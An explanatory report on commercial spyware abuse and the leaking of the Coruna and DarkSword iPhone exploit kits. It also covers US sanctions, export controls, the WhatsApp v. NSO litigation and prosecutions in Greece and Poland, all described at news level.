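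The Greek government admitted that its intelligence service had put a conventional wiretap on Androulakis's phone, but denied using Predator. More than two dozen of the 87 targets were also under surveillance by the intelligence service, which suggests that whoever sent the links shared its interests. A Supreme Court prosecutor nevertheless concluded in 2024 that no state agency was involved. A court has since convicted four people linked to Intellexa, but the public still doesn't know who operated the spyware.

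Paragon said it sold its Graphite spyware only to democracies and had better safeguards than NSO. In January 2025, WhatsApp told roughly 90 people that attackers had targeted them with Graphite. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who run a charity that rescues migrants at sea. Citizen Lab then found traces of the spyware on the phones of people WhatsApp had warned. Later that year, it confirmed Graphite infections on the iPhones of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino, and a second European journalist.

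The Italian parliament's intelligence committee reported in June 2025 that the country's services had used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia, who run a rescue charity, as part of investigations into illegal immigration. It found no evidence that the services had hacked the journalist Cancellato, which left his case unexplained. The services had legal authorisation to hack Casarini and Caccia and don't regard it as abuse, but critics of the spyware trade do.

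### Serbia and Al Jazeera in 2026

Similar cases are still emerging. In September 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, identified 14 people targeted with spyware around the time of local elections in March, including student activists, a member of parliament and a local official. Citizen Lab confirmed that one student's phone had been infected with Pegasus through a zero-click attack between December 2025 and January 2026, and Amnesty confirmed NoviSpy on two devices.

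A month later, Citizen Lab found with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student protests. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) also discusses Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated corruption in a property development. He had received an Apple warning in August, and tests on his phone were still under way. The evidence in his case is weaker than in the rector's, because the warning suggests that someone targeted him but doesn't identify the product or show whether the attack succeeded.

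The findings on the rector came out six days before a national election (Smalley, 2026, *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say*). Serbian authorities made no immediate comment and had denied being behind earlier attacks (AP, 2026, *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says*). The forensic evidence doesn't identify the Pegasus customer. But the choice of victims, the timing and the NoviSpy infections in police custody all point to a Serbian agency, and no other government has an obvious interest in Serbian students and their rector.

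In the latest case at Al Jazeera, Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) concludes with high confidence that online ads infected devices there with Candiru's spyware. The Israeli advertising company Discover-Tech bought the ad space. Its server checked who was viewing each ad, and the attack went only to chosen targets, who didn't have to click on anything.

News reports differ on how many devices the ads infected. Smalley (*Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, 2026) writes that they infected devices used by at least 45 journalists, while Kaňuchová (*Inside the Spyware Pipeline Hidden in Online Advertising*, 2026) writes that at least 45 devices were targets. It is safest to conclude that attackers targeted at least 45 devices and infected some or all of them. The evidence includes a spyware file from one device and network records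 showing that devices contacted Discover-Tech, then a Candiru server that screened targets, and then another that controlled the spyware. Rijo (*Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, 2026) separates these records from the researchers' inferences, such as their view that Discover-Tech was mainly a front for spying.

The much larger numbers in the coverage are counts of advertisements. Discover-Tech won about 442 million ad placements between March and June 2026, and some of its ads appeared on NATO and US defence networks, though that doesn't mean it hacked anyone there. Confiant, an advertising security company that investigated separately, found that ads tied to Candiru were a tiny fraction of the total (Satter, 2026, *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation, researchers say*). Neither Candiru nor Discover-Tech answered Citizen Lab's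 questions before it published.

### What vendors say about the evidence

NSO says it cuts off customers who misuse Pegasus, but it rarely discusses individual cases. When a French judge questioned its co-founder, Shalev Hulio, in January 2026, Hulio said 11 times that Israeli law didn't allow him to answer. Asked about Morocco, he said only that he knew Morocco had denied buying Pegasus.

One case supports NSO's claim that it acts on abuse. In 2020 it warned a British lawyer that someone might have used Pegasus on the phones of Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, and her solicitor, Fiona Shackleton. The former couple were fighting over their children in the High Court in London. In 2021 the court found that the sheikh's agents had probably hacked six phones with his express or implied authority, which he denied. NSO ended the customer's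 contract and said it had changed Pegasus so that foreign customers couldn't use it on British numbers.

This is a rare case in which a court heard evidence and decided which government was responsible. It also shows that NSO can sometimes discover abuse and stop it. But the customer was in the United Arab Emirates, and NSO had kept supplying Pegasus there after Mansoor's case made headlines four years earlier. NSO ended the contract after the ruler's agents had read the other side's communications during a trial.

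How many other abuses NSO could have caught depends on how much it can see of its customers' activity. According to the French intelligence memo, it is "highly likely" that NSO knows which phones its customers target. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's Security Lab, was more cautious, telling OCCRP that there is no public evidence that NSO can directly read the data its customers collect. But he said that NSO manages many of the servers and accounts they need, and that its support staff appear to get deep access to customers' systems when the customer agrees. Etienne Maynier of Human Rights Watch pointed out that NSO has several times assured the public that particular people were not targets, which is hard to reconcile with its claim not to know who the targets are.

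### Why nobody knows how common abuse is

Nearly all known cases of abuse began with someone who had reason to suspect an attack, or with researchers searching a list for journalists and activists. Legitimate uses are less likely to come to light, because nobody offers drug traffickers free forensic tests and police don't announce that they used Pegasus to catch a suspect. The confirmed abuses could therefore be most of what customers do with spyware or a small part of it.

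Some use of spyware is legitimate. Safir said he had also worked on the phones of a terrorist group, and the Pegasus Project's list included people any government would want to watch. Google's Threat Analysis Group says spyware reaches few people compared with other kinds of cyber attack, but it is concerned because those few include people whose work matters to everyone else, such as reporters and opposition candidates.

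The least biased sample comes from WhatsApp, which in 2019 used its own systems to identify about 1,400 users whom NSO's customers had attacked over a few weeks. The list therefore didn't depend on anyone's suspicions. Citizen Lab helped to work out who the users were and recognised more than 100 of them, about 7 percent, as human rights defenders, journalists and other members of civil society, in at least 20 countries.

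The 7 percent figure is a minimum, because the researchers counted only people they could identify and left out politicians and officials whom a government had no legitimate reason to hack. The true share of improper targets among those 1,400 could be several times higher. The figure also covers only one exploit during one short period, so it can't represent the whole trade. Still, 7 percent is too high for abuse to be a rare accident.

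Poland may eventually provide a better figure for how often state agencies abuse spyware. In 2024 its justice minister, Adam Bodnar, reported that state agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. That total comes from official records and covers ordinary criminal investigations as well as political spying. If prosecutors or a court reviewed every case and published the results, Poland would be the first country where anyone could calculate the rate of abuse. Even then, the rate would depend on what counts as abuse, since many people object to the Spanish and Italian cases even though they had legal authorisation.

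### Where vetting fails

Scoring countries, as NSO does, can rule out the worst governments, but the Polish, Spanish and Italian cases show why it isn't enough. A country with a good record can still have one agency or minister with a reason to spy on opponents. A national score also doesn't measure how a particular agency defines a security threat.

Vendors approve a government when they sign a contract, but it may then use the software for years under leaders whom nobody vetted. Even a change of government for the better may not stop the abuse, since infections in Mexico continued under a president who had promised to end them.

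Intermediaries can weaken the checks further. If Safir is right about Morocco, NSO's contract was with a private company, and the agency that did the hacking never signed anything. NSO must have known who the user was, because its staff demonstrated Pegasus to DGST officers. But promises about lawful use are harder to enforce when the user isn't a party to them. In a similar mistake in the advertising industry, Google and a trade body listed Discover-Tech as an approved company from 2020 until October 2026, relying mainly on what such companies say about themselves.

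Abuse of NSO's spyware continued after the company strengthened its human rights checks. Students and a university rector in Serbia were infected years after NSO had introduced its scoring system and begun publishing transparency reports. These infections are a better test of the present system than cases like Mansoor's, because NSO could fairly object that its checks were weaker in 2016. Paragon had years to learn from NSO's mistakes, and its software still ended up on journalists' phones.

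Vetting may still prevent some abuse that counts of victims can't show, because they don't include people who would have been hacked if a vendor hadn't refused a sale. But a refusal protects those people only if the government can't buy a similar product elsewhere. Safir recalled that in 2022, when the DGST heard rumours that NSO was no longer available, other companies came to offer their products. One of them had been founded by two former NSO employees.

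## Do the tools stay with the governments that bought them?

Exploits made for governments have repeatedly reached foreign spies and ordinary thieves. In 2026, criminals were stealing cryptocurrency with two iPhone exploit kits that spyware vendors' customers had used earlier. Complete products such as Pegasus are harder to steal, because they depend on the vendor's servers, support staff and supply of new exploits.

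### Why exploits leak

Someone can copy an exploit without removing the original, so the owner may not notice for years. Restricting access to the code provides only limited protection, because engineers have to update it and customers have to use it.

Every use also risks letting someone else obtain the exploit. The customer has to send it to the target's phone, and a copy may survive there or on a server along the way. When Citizen Lab captured exploits, it reported them to Apple, but a hostile intelligence service that captured one could keep it secret and use it.

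Brokers can resell an exploit, and a vendor's own employees can take the code home and sell it. A buyer who has paid for exclusive use has little way of checking that nobody else has a copy.

Criminals may also find an exploit worth buying after a patch has removed most of its value to governments. Police who want one suspect's messages need an exploit that works on that suspect's phone, and a flaw that Apple fixed a year ago may be no help. A thief who doesn't care whose phone it is can try the same exploit on a million phones and rob the owners who haven't updated.

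### Coruna

An exploit kit packages several exploit chains with code that checks each visiting phone and picks the chain that fits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits in five chains that could break into iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through 17.2.1 (December 2023).

Google first captured parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it against a few chosen targets. Apple had patched the browser flaw used in that attack 13 months earlier, in January 2024.

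In the summer of 2025 Google found that many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops, local services and industrial equipment suppliers, were invisibly loading the same code. The attack targeted only selected iPhone users in one area. Google attributes the campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group.

By the end of the year the kit was on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged people to visit on an iPhone. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone, wherever its owner was. In one instance the criminals had deployed the developers' debug version, which left the exploits and their internal names readable. Google learned from it that the developers probably called the kit Coruna.

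Thieves used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 Apple devices, according to Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*. The implant at the end of the exploit chain looked for cryptocurrency wallets and searched the owner's notes for phrases such as "bank account", which Google did not expect from a surveillance vendor. Its log messages were in Chinese, and Google's analysts thought an AI model might have written some of the comments. The exploits, by contrast, came with extensive notes in native English. Someone had evidently attached a new program for stealing money to exploits that other people had written.

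Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but it suspects "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". The three groups used the same framework, so they can't have developed their exploits independently. But Google may not have seen the groups in the order in which they got the kit. The Russians might have supplied the criminals, or each group might have bought a copy from the same seller.

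### DarkSword

Two weeks after the Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a newer kit that had spread faster. DarkSword combined six vulnerabilities, some of them zero-days, to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. In November 2025 an unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat page. Later that month Google saw it in Turkey, in activity linked to the Turkish spyware vendor PARS Defense, and in January 2026 another PARS customer used it in Malaysia. The Russian group that had used Coruna in Ukraine was using DarkSword there by December 2025.

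These groups had different versions of the tool. The Saudi campaign's copy had a bug that sent some phones the wrong exploit, and at first it didn't cover iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier. Google inferred that this version was written months before the group obtained or used it. PARS had a copy that sent the right exploit and covered iOS 18.7. The Russian group started later than the other two, but its copy didn't cover iOS 18.7. Each group also installed a different implant.

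This pattern could have arisen without any theft if a developer or broker sold DarkSword to several customers at different times. Google does not identify the developer, and no published evidence shows that one government had the kit first and lost it. DarkSword's early history is better evidence that sellers supply many buyers than that governments fail to guard what they buy.

DarkSword clearly leaked later. Its code ended up on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, apparently by accident. *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub* (Antipov, 2026) reports that seven or eight independent groups were using it by August 2026. In October, *New DarkSword iPhone Variant Steals Keychain, Wallet Data* (Jungco, 2026) described a version that steals saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and accepts remote commands.

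Russian spies also kept using DarkSword. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists it among the tools of a Russian espionage group that also ran much of its hacking with Claude models. Anthropic's attribution fits public reports on Midnight Blizzard (also known as APT29). The hackers broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to the group's servers, where they had malware ready for computers and phones. They were especially interested in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. Anthropic does not report how many iPhones they got into.

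In October, the French security company Sekoia discovered a campaign that it separately linked to APT29, one of the world's most capable hacking groups. The attackers had hacked websites and a Ukrainian web analytics service, whose code many other sites load, and used them to deliver DarkSword's exploits to iPhones, according to The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026). They used DarkSword even though other people had written it and Apple had already patched the flaws it exploited. Sekoia couldn't tell whether the group wanted particular visitors or as many unpatched phones as possible.

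### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

The Coruna and DarkSword investigations started from the attacks and couldn't establish who first passed the code on. In one US criminal case, the thief is known. Peter Williams, a former employee of Australia's signals intelligence agency, worked for Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that builds hacking tools, and became its general manager in October 2024. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* states that Trenchant meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies, and that the broker advertises to customers including the Russian government.

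*The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, from journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, reconstructs the thefts from court documents. Trenchant kept its tools on a network with no internet connection, so outsiders could not reach them remotely. Williams had full access to that network and carried the code out on a portable device. In April 2022 he wrote to the broker, Operation Zero, under a false name and agreed to sell the first tool for $240,000. His contracts promised him about $4 million in total, and he received roughly $1.3 million of it.

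The contracts also offered Williams further payments for updates, such as a version that got around a software maker's patch. Operation Zero was trying to buy a tool that would keep working, which is what a vendor's legitimate customers get. An insider who stays in the job can provide those updates, unlike a thief who takes a single copy.

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company put Williams in charge of its investigation and dismissed one of his subordinates. Williams learned that a South Korean broker was reselling some of the code he had sold to the Russians. He kept selling, and in June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, he agreed to sell an eighth tool for $500,000. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

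Williams's lawyer argued that he had chosen the tools least likely to cause harm, and that prosecutors couldn't show he knew they would reach the Russian government. Even if both points are true, the South Korean sales show that he had little control over the code after he sold it.

Smalley describes the Coruna kit as "directly tied" to Williams's actions, but doesn't say who made the connection or on what evidence. The claim has two parts, that Trenchant built Coruna and that Williams sold it.

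The first part has reasonable support. Two anonymous former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part, as Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) recounts. Rocky Cole, co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, independently thought the code resembled tools that others had publicly attributed to the US government, and the notes in native English fit that view.

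The evidence for the second part is circumstantial. A Russian broker bought Trenchant's code between 2022 and 2025, and a suspected Russian espionage group was using Coruna by the summer of 2025. But prosecutors have not disclosed what the eight tools were designed to attack. The dismissed employee told TechCrunch that Trenchant suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser, so at least some of the missing code may not have been for iPhones. Coruna also has 23 exploits, more than the number of tools, although one tool could contain several exploits. Trenchant probably built part of Coruna, and Williams is a plausible source of the leak, but nobody has published proof that he was.

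### Earlier leaks

The pattern goes back to at least 2015, when a hacker published files from Hacking Team. The files included an exploit for an unpatched flaw in Adobe Flash, and criminals were using the exploit within days.

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry attack, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It disrupted hospitals across England. In June Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The worst known leak of a hacking tool was therefore of one a government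 had built itself, so states that build their tools instead of buying them also risk leaks.

Google's Threat Analysis Group reported in August 2024 that attackers it linked to the Russian group APT29 had also used exploits identical or strikingly similar to ones that the spyware vendors Intellexa and NSO had used earlier. The attackers had hacked Mongolian government websites and used them to attack visitors' phones. Google didn't know how the attackers got the exploits. They might have captured them, stolen them or bought them from the same source as the vendors. Only capture or theft would mean that a vendor or its customer had lost control of the exploits.

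These cases can't show how often exploits spread, because outsiders usually find out only when someone captures the same code in two places or a seller gets caught. The known cases are therefore a minimum.

### Who is still exposed

Most leaked exploits attack flaws that already have patches, which limits the harm. Patches were available before WannaCry, the attacks in Mongolia and Google's first sighting of Coruna. Coruna also stops running if the phone is in Lockdown Mode or the owner is browsing privately. DarkSword is a partial exception, since several groups already had it when Google reported its flaws to Apple in late 2025. Apple fixed most of them before iOS 26.3, which fixed the rest in early 2026. Still, someone who installs updates promptly has faced little risk from leaked exploits.

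Many people don't install updates. iVerify, which offers free checks for spyware, scanned hundreds of thousands of consumers' devices and found about one infection per thousand scans, Smalley reports. Around three quarters of all its detections were infections by criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, and the rest were commercial spyware such as Pegasus. Its users chose to have their phones checked, so they aren't a random sample, and the company benefits from alarm about spyware. The rate was lower on phones in large organisations, at 0.7 per thousand, which iVerify credited to enforced updates and other protections.

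Criminals have also found ways to reach many of these people at once. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) describe an operation that buys online advertisements and attacks the iPhone of anyone who taps one. Between May and November 2026, they linked it to more than 480 web domains and found targets in over 47 countries. The operation's software recorded which advertising channel had led to each stolen wallet.

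On 16 November an attacker planted code in scripts loaded by the websites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN, the BBC and Zoom. The code was meant mainly to steal card details and cryptocurrency payments, but on iPhones it was also set to load an exploit kit, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026). Roshan and Stein identify the exploits as Coruna and DarkSword. The company that analysed the scripts reported no cases of iPhones being taken over.

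On 30 November, WhatsApp responded to the wider wave of infections by telling iPhone owners to update and announcing that it would require everyone on a vulnerable version to do so over the coming weeks. Telegram issued a similar warning (Arghire, 2026, *Telegram, WhatsApp Urge Users to Immediately Update Older iPhones*). Neither company named the tools involved, but The Hacker News, in *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026), considers Coruna and DarkSword likely. The requirement will push many people to update, but it can't help those whose phones are too old to run a safe version, and they may lose access to WhatsApp. Apple also issued several of the Coruna fixes for older versions of iOS, so an old iPhone may have some protection if its owner installs them.

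In the debate over whether police hacking is safer than a backdoor, the leaks support the EDPS's warning that a flaw kept for use against suspects can end up harming people no government is investigating. They also show a weakness in Bellovin and colleagues' proposal to require police to report flaws at once. Earlier reports would have led to earlier patches, but many of the recent victims were robbed through flaws that Apple had fixed long before.

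Attackers can also learn methods from a leak that stay useful after the original flaws are patched. Google warned that several groups had learned advanced techniques from Coruna and could combine them with newly discovered vulnerabilities. The advertising criminals seem to be trying to do this. Source code they left exposed in November chose one of four kits based on the phone's iOS version. One of the two unfamiliar kits was for versions that Coruna didn't cover, and the other was for phones already patched against DarkSword, including those running iOS 26.3. The exploits for both were missing from the exposed files, so Roshan and Stein couldn't tell whether either works.

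## Have sanctions, lawsuits and export rules slowed the trade?

Legal and diplomatic pressure has badly hurt a few spyware vendors, especially NSO, but the overall trade appears to have kept growing. Export rules limit whom vendors may sell to, blacklists and sanctions cut vendors off from suppliers and banks, and lawsuits and prosecutions punish past attacks. Until 2025, the United States went further than any other government, but it has since relaxed some of its measures.

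### Export controls

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that keep common lists of weapons and sensitive technology, added products connected with "intrusion software" to those lists. Korzak describes this as the first multilateral attempt to regulate commercial spyware directly. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself which sales it licenses.

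The entry defined intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and that either takes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. States agreed to control the systems that create, deliver and operate such software, along with the "technology" for developing it.

Security researchers objected mainly to the word "technology", which in export law includes technical know-how. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's program, writes an exploit to prove it, and emails the company an explanation. On a broad reading, that email exports technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher would need a licence before warning the company. Unlike spyware vendors, volunteer researchers usually don't have lawyers or months to wait for a licence.

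The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in May 2015. Google replied that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a contest in Japan at which researchers demonstrate phone exploits so that manufacturers can fix them. The department shelved its proposal, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. American controls based on the revised wording took effect only in 2022.

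European governments had started using export rules earlier. In 2016, the year after Hacking Team's files leaked, Italy revoked the company's general export licence, so it needed separate permission for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with supplying spyware to Turkey without a licence, but the company had closed the year before. In both cases the authorities acted after years of sales, and by then many customers were buying from Israeli companies.

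Israel isn't a Wassenaar member, though it bases its export controls on the group's lists. In November 2021 it shortened its list of eligible buyers, removing Morocco, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Calcalist. NSO's figures are consistent with some effect. The company reported 60 customers in 40 countries in its first transparency report, from mid-2021, and had 56 customers in 31 countries at the end of 2023. It lost almost a quarter of its countries but few of its customers, perhaps because it sold to more agencies in the countries that remained. NSO also ended some contracts itself, so Israel's shorter list doesn't explain the whole decline.

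### The American blacklist and sanctions

On 3 November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. It accused NSO of supplying spyware that foreign governments used to "maliciously target" journalists, activists, officials and others. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on the list, and officials would review applications with a presumption of denial, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). Spyware vendors need American products, including computers, cloud services and iPhones for testing exploits. The department added Intellexa to the list in July 2023.

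The US government also used three other measures, which work differently:

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American exports to the company | Buying from the company or investing in it |
| Treasury sanctions | Nearly all dealings with Americans, and property in the United States | Business abroad with no American involvement |
| Executive Order 14093 | Federal agencies' use of spyware they judge risky | Other spyware, and state and local police |
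| Visa bans | Travel to the United States | Running the business from elsewhere |

The gap in the first row allowed the American firm Integrity Partners to invest in Candiru in early 2025, more than three years after Candiru was blacklisted.

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14093 in March 2023. Officials said at the time that commercial spyware had targeted at least 50 US government personnel abroad. The order forbids federal agencies to use spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government, but it doesn't ban spyware outright. When judging the risk, an agency can consider whether the vendor has cancelled contracts with customers who misused the product, so dropping an abusive customer improves a vendor's chances of selling to American agencies.

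That may be a stronger incentive than punishment, because vendors badly want American customers. NSO has spent nearly $8 million lobbying the US government since 2020, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). The FBI tested Pegasus in 2020 and 2021, before the blacklisting. NSO has since written in a court filing that it is "reasonably foreseeable" that an American agency will use Pegasus.

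In February 2024, the State Department announced visa bans for people involved in misusing spyware, and that April it applied them to 13 people. It didn't name them, so outsiders can't check whether any of them left the business.

Treasury sanctions are the harshest of the four measures. They freeze a person's property in the United States, bar Americans from dealing with that person, and extend to any company at least half owned by sanctioned people, as the law firm Willkie (2024) explains. Because banks elsewhere need access to dollars, they often refuse such customers too. The Treasury Department announced sanctions on two people and five entities connected with Intellexa in *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024). Six months later the department added five more people and the Aliada Group, a company in the British Virgin Islands. According to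 ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, the department alleged that Aliada had enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions.

When American officials announced the second round of sanctions, they acknowledged that Intellexa had kept selling its spyware, according to The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa*. Shortly before, researchers had found signs of likely new customers in countries including Angola, Madagascar and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

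### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in a federal court in California in October 2019, five months after stopping the attacks on about 1,400 of its users. It accused NSO of breaking American and Californian laws against hacking, and of breaking WhatsApp's terms of service by sending exploits through its servers.

NSO first argued that the court couldn't hear the case. American courts generally can't try foreign governments, and NSO claimed the same immunity because it worked for them. An appeals court rejected this argument in November 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in January 2023. Any vendor that sells only to governments could have tried the same defence, so the ruling may prove more important than the damages.

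The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, later ordered NSO to hand over Pegasus's source code. NSO didn't produce it in a form that WhatsApp's lawyers could use in California, so she penalised the company. In December 2024 she ruled that NSO was liable, which left a jury to decide only how much it should pay.

On 6 May 2025 the jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of responding to the attacks and about $167.3 million in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reported that in October Hamilton found the punitive damages excessive and cut them to $4 million. That lowered them from about 376 times the compensation to nine times. Based on NSO's 2020 revenue of $243 million, the jury's total award equalled about eight months of sales, and the reduced total of about $4.4 million equalled less than a week.

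Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction forbidding NSO to target WhatsApp or its users. The injunction threatened NSO's business more than the reduced damages did. NSO's appeal was still pending in May 2026. The injunction doesn't cover attacks through other companies' software, and Pegasus infected a student's phone in Serbia after Hamilton issued it.

In June 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said it had disrupted new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reports that Meta linked the attempts to NSO and asked the court to find that the company had disobeyed the order and was in contempt.

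On 16 October, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp's evidence came from one witness, Andrew Blaich, a security engineer at Meta. He had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing, including connections to servers it believed NSO controlled (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). But Meta wouldn't disclose the markers it had used to link the accounts to NSO, as Rijo (2026) also reports in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*. Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave.

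Contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil claims. Her decision therefore means that WhatsApp hadn't proved a violation, not that NSO obeyed the injunction. WhatsApp had a reason for its secrecy, since a vendor that knows how a platform spots the vendor's accounts can change them. A court can keep evidence from the public, but a defendant normally has a right to contest it, so at least NSO's lawyers would have had to see it. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity".

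Apple sued NSO in November 2021 and dropped the case in September 2024 because continuing risked exposing what it called "vital security information".

Individual victims have found it harder to get their cases heard. Journalists from El Faro, a news organisation in Central America, sued NSO in California after Pegasus attacks on their phones. A judge dismissed their case, an appeals court revived it, and on 30 September 2026 the lower court dismissed it again, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal. Most people whose phones NSO's customers have hacked lack the wealth and the California servers of the company that has so far won against NSO.

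### Prosecutions in Greece and Poland

Criminal cases can punish individuals, including officials who ordered an attack. In February 2026, a Greek court convicted Tal Dilian and three others, all on the supplier's side. A prosecutor had already cleared the state agencies, so nobody stood trial for choosing the victims.

Polish prosecutors have pursued the buyers of spyware. Before the recent charges against nine people, they had accused Michał Woś, a former deputy justice minister, of improperly moving 25 million zloty from a fund for crime victims to pay for Pegasus. Prosecutors could investigate these cases only after voters had removed the government that bought the spyware. Members of the former ruling party call such cases political revenge, and the nine have not yet been tried. Ministers have less reason to fear such prosecution if they expect to stay in power, or if they serve in a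 weakly governed state, where prosecutors often answer to the government they would have to investigate.

### International codes and the European inquiry

The Pall Mall Process covers spyware, hackers for hire, and the markets where people sell vulnerabilities and exploits. Under its 2025 code, governments promise to write policies on their own use of hacking tools, and to check vendors' security and respect for international law before buying from them. A separate code for companies was still in preparation when Korzak wrote in January 2026.

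Greece and Italy were among the first governments to endorse the code for states, but Israel, where many vendors began, was not. Critics told the organisers that the promises were too weak, and nobody can enforce them. The code may still help an official who wants to refuse a bad purchase, but no public evidence yet links it to a cancelled contract. Korzak asks whether spyware will eventually need binding international rules like those for aviation or finance, and thinks such rules are unlikely at present.

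The European Parliament tried to get firmer commitments within the EU. In March 2022, after the Pegasus Project, it set up a committee of inquiry called PEGA. In June 2023 the Parliament voted that member states should use spyware only if they had investigated past abuses, brought their laws up to European standards and revoked export licences that broke EU rules. It also asked the European Commission to propose common rules.

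These were recommendations, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. By the end of 2025 the Commission still hadn't proposed a general law on spyware, but the EU had adopted the European Media Freedom Act, whose limits on using spyware against journalists took effect in August 2025. Under the act, authorities normally need a judge's permission in advance, and the investigation has to concern a serious crime. The act gives opposition politicians and activists no similar protection, so it wouldn't have covered most of the Catalan targets. The known Graphite infections of journalists in Italy happened before the limits took effect, so they aren't evidence of whether the act works.

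### Washington changes course

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary in September 2024. The Biden administration stopped work on it the following month to check whether it complied with the executive order. In August 2025, under President Donald Trump, ICE reactivated the contract. By then Paragon had an American owner, which might have eased worries about a foreign company holding American data, though ICE didn't give that as its reason. Access Now called on the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, to suspend all its spyware contracts until its inspector general confirmed that they complied.

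ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress in a letter on 1 April 2026 that he had approved a spyware tool because foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers used encrypted messaging. He said he had certified that using it complied with the order, but he didn't name the tool. A procurement notice showed that the Paragon contract had already closed on 20 January.

In May the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or with the company that bought it, according to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). DHS wouldn't say whether agents could still get Paragon's tools through a third party, or whether ICE used another vendor. All these statements could be true if ICE had switched suppliers or bought Paragon's Graphite spyware through a reseller.

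Congress has learned little more. In July 2026 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) published a letter from its senior Democrat, Gary Peters, who wrote that ICE and its parent department had given no substantive reply to requests dating back to December 2025. He asked how many times ICE had used Graphite, on whom, and under what legal authority. The news site 404 Media sued for the contract and received a copy that was almost entirely blacked out, including the description of the software's features. No public evidence shows that ICE has used spyware on a protester or political opponent, but ICE has withheld the records that could rule this out.

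On 30 December 2025, the Treasury Department lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa: Sara Hamou, a Polish specialist in setting up offshore companies; Andrea Gambazzi, a Swiss businessman whose company held the distribution rights to Predator; and Merom Harpaz, an Israeli whom the department had called a top executive of the group. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the department described the step as part of its "normal administrative process" after the three asked it to reconsider.

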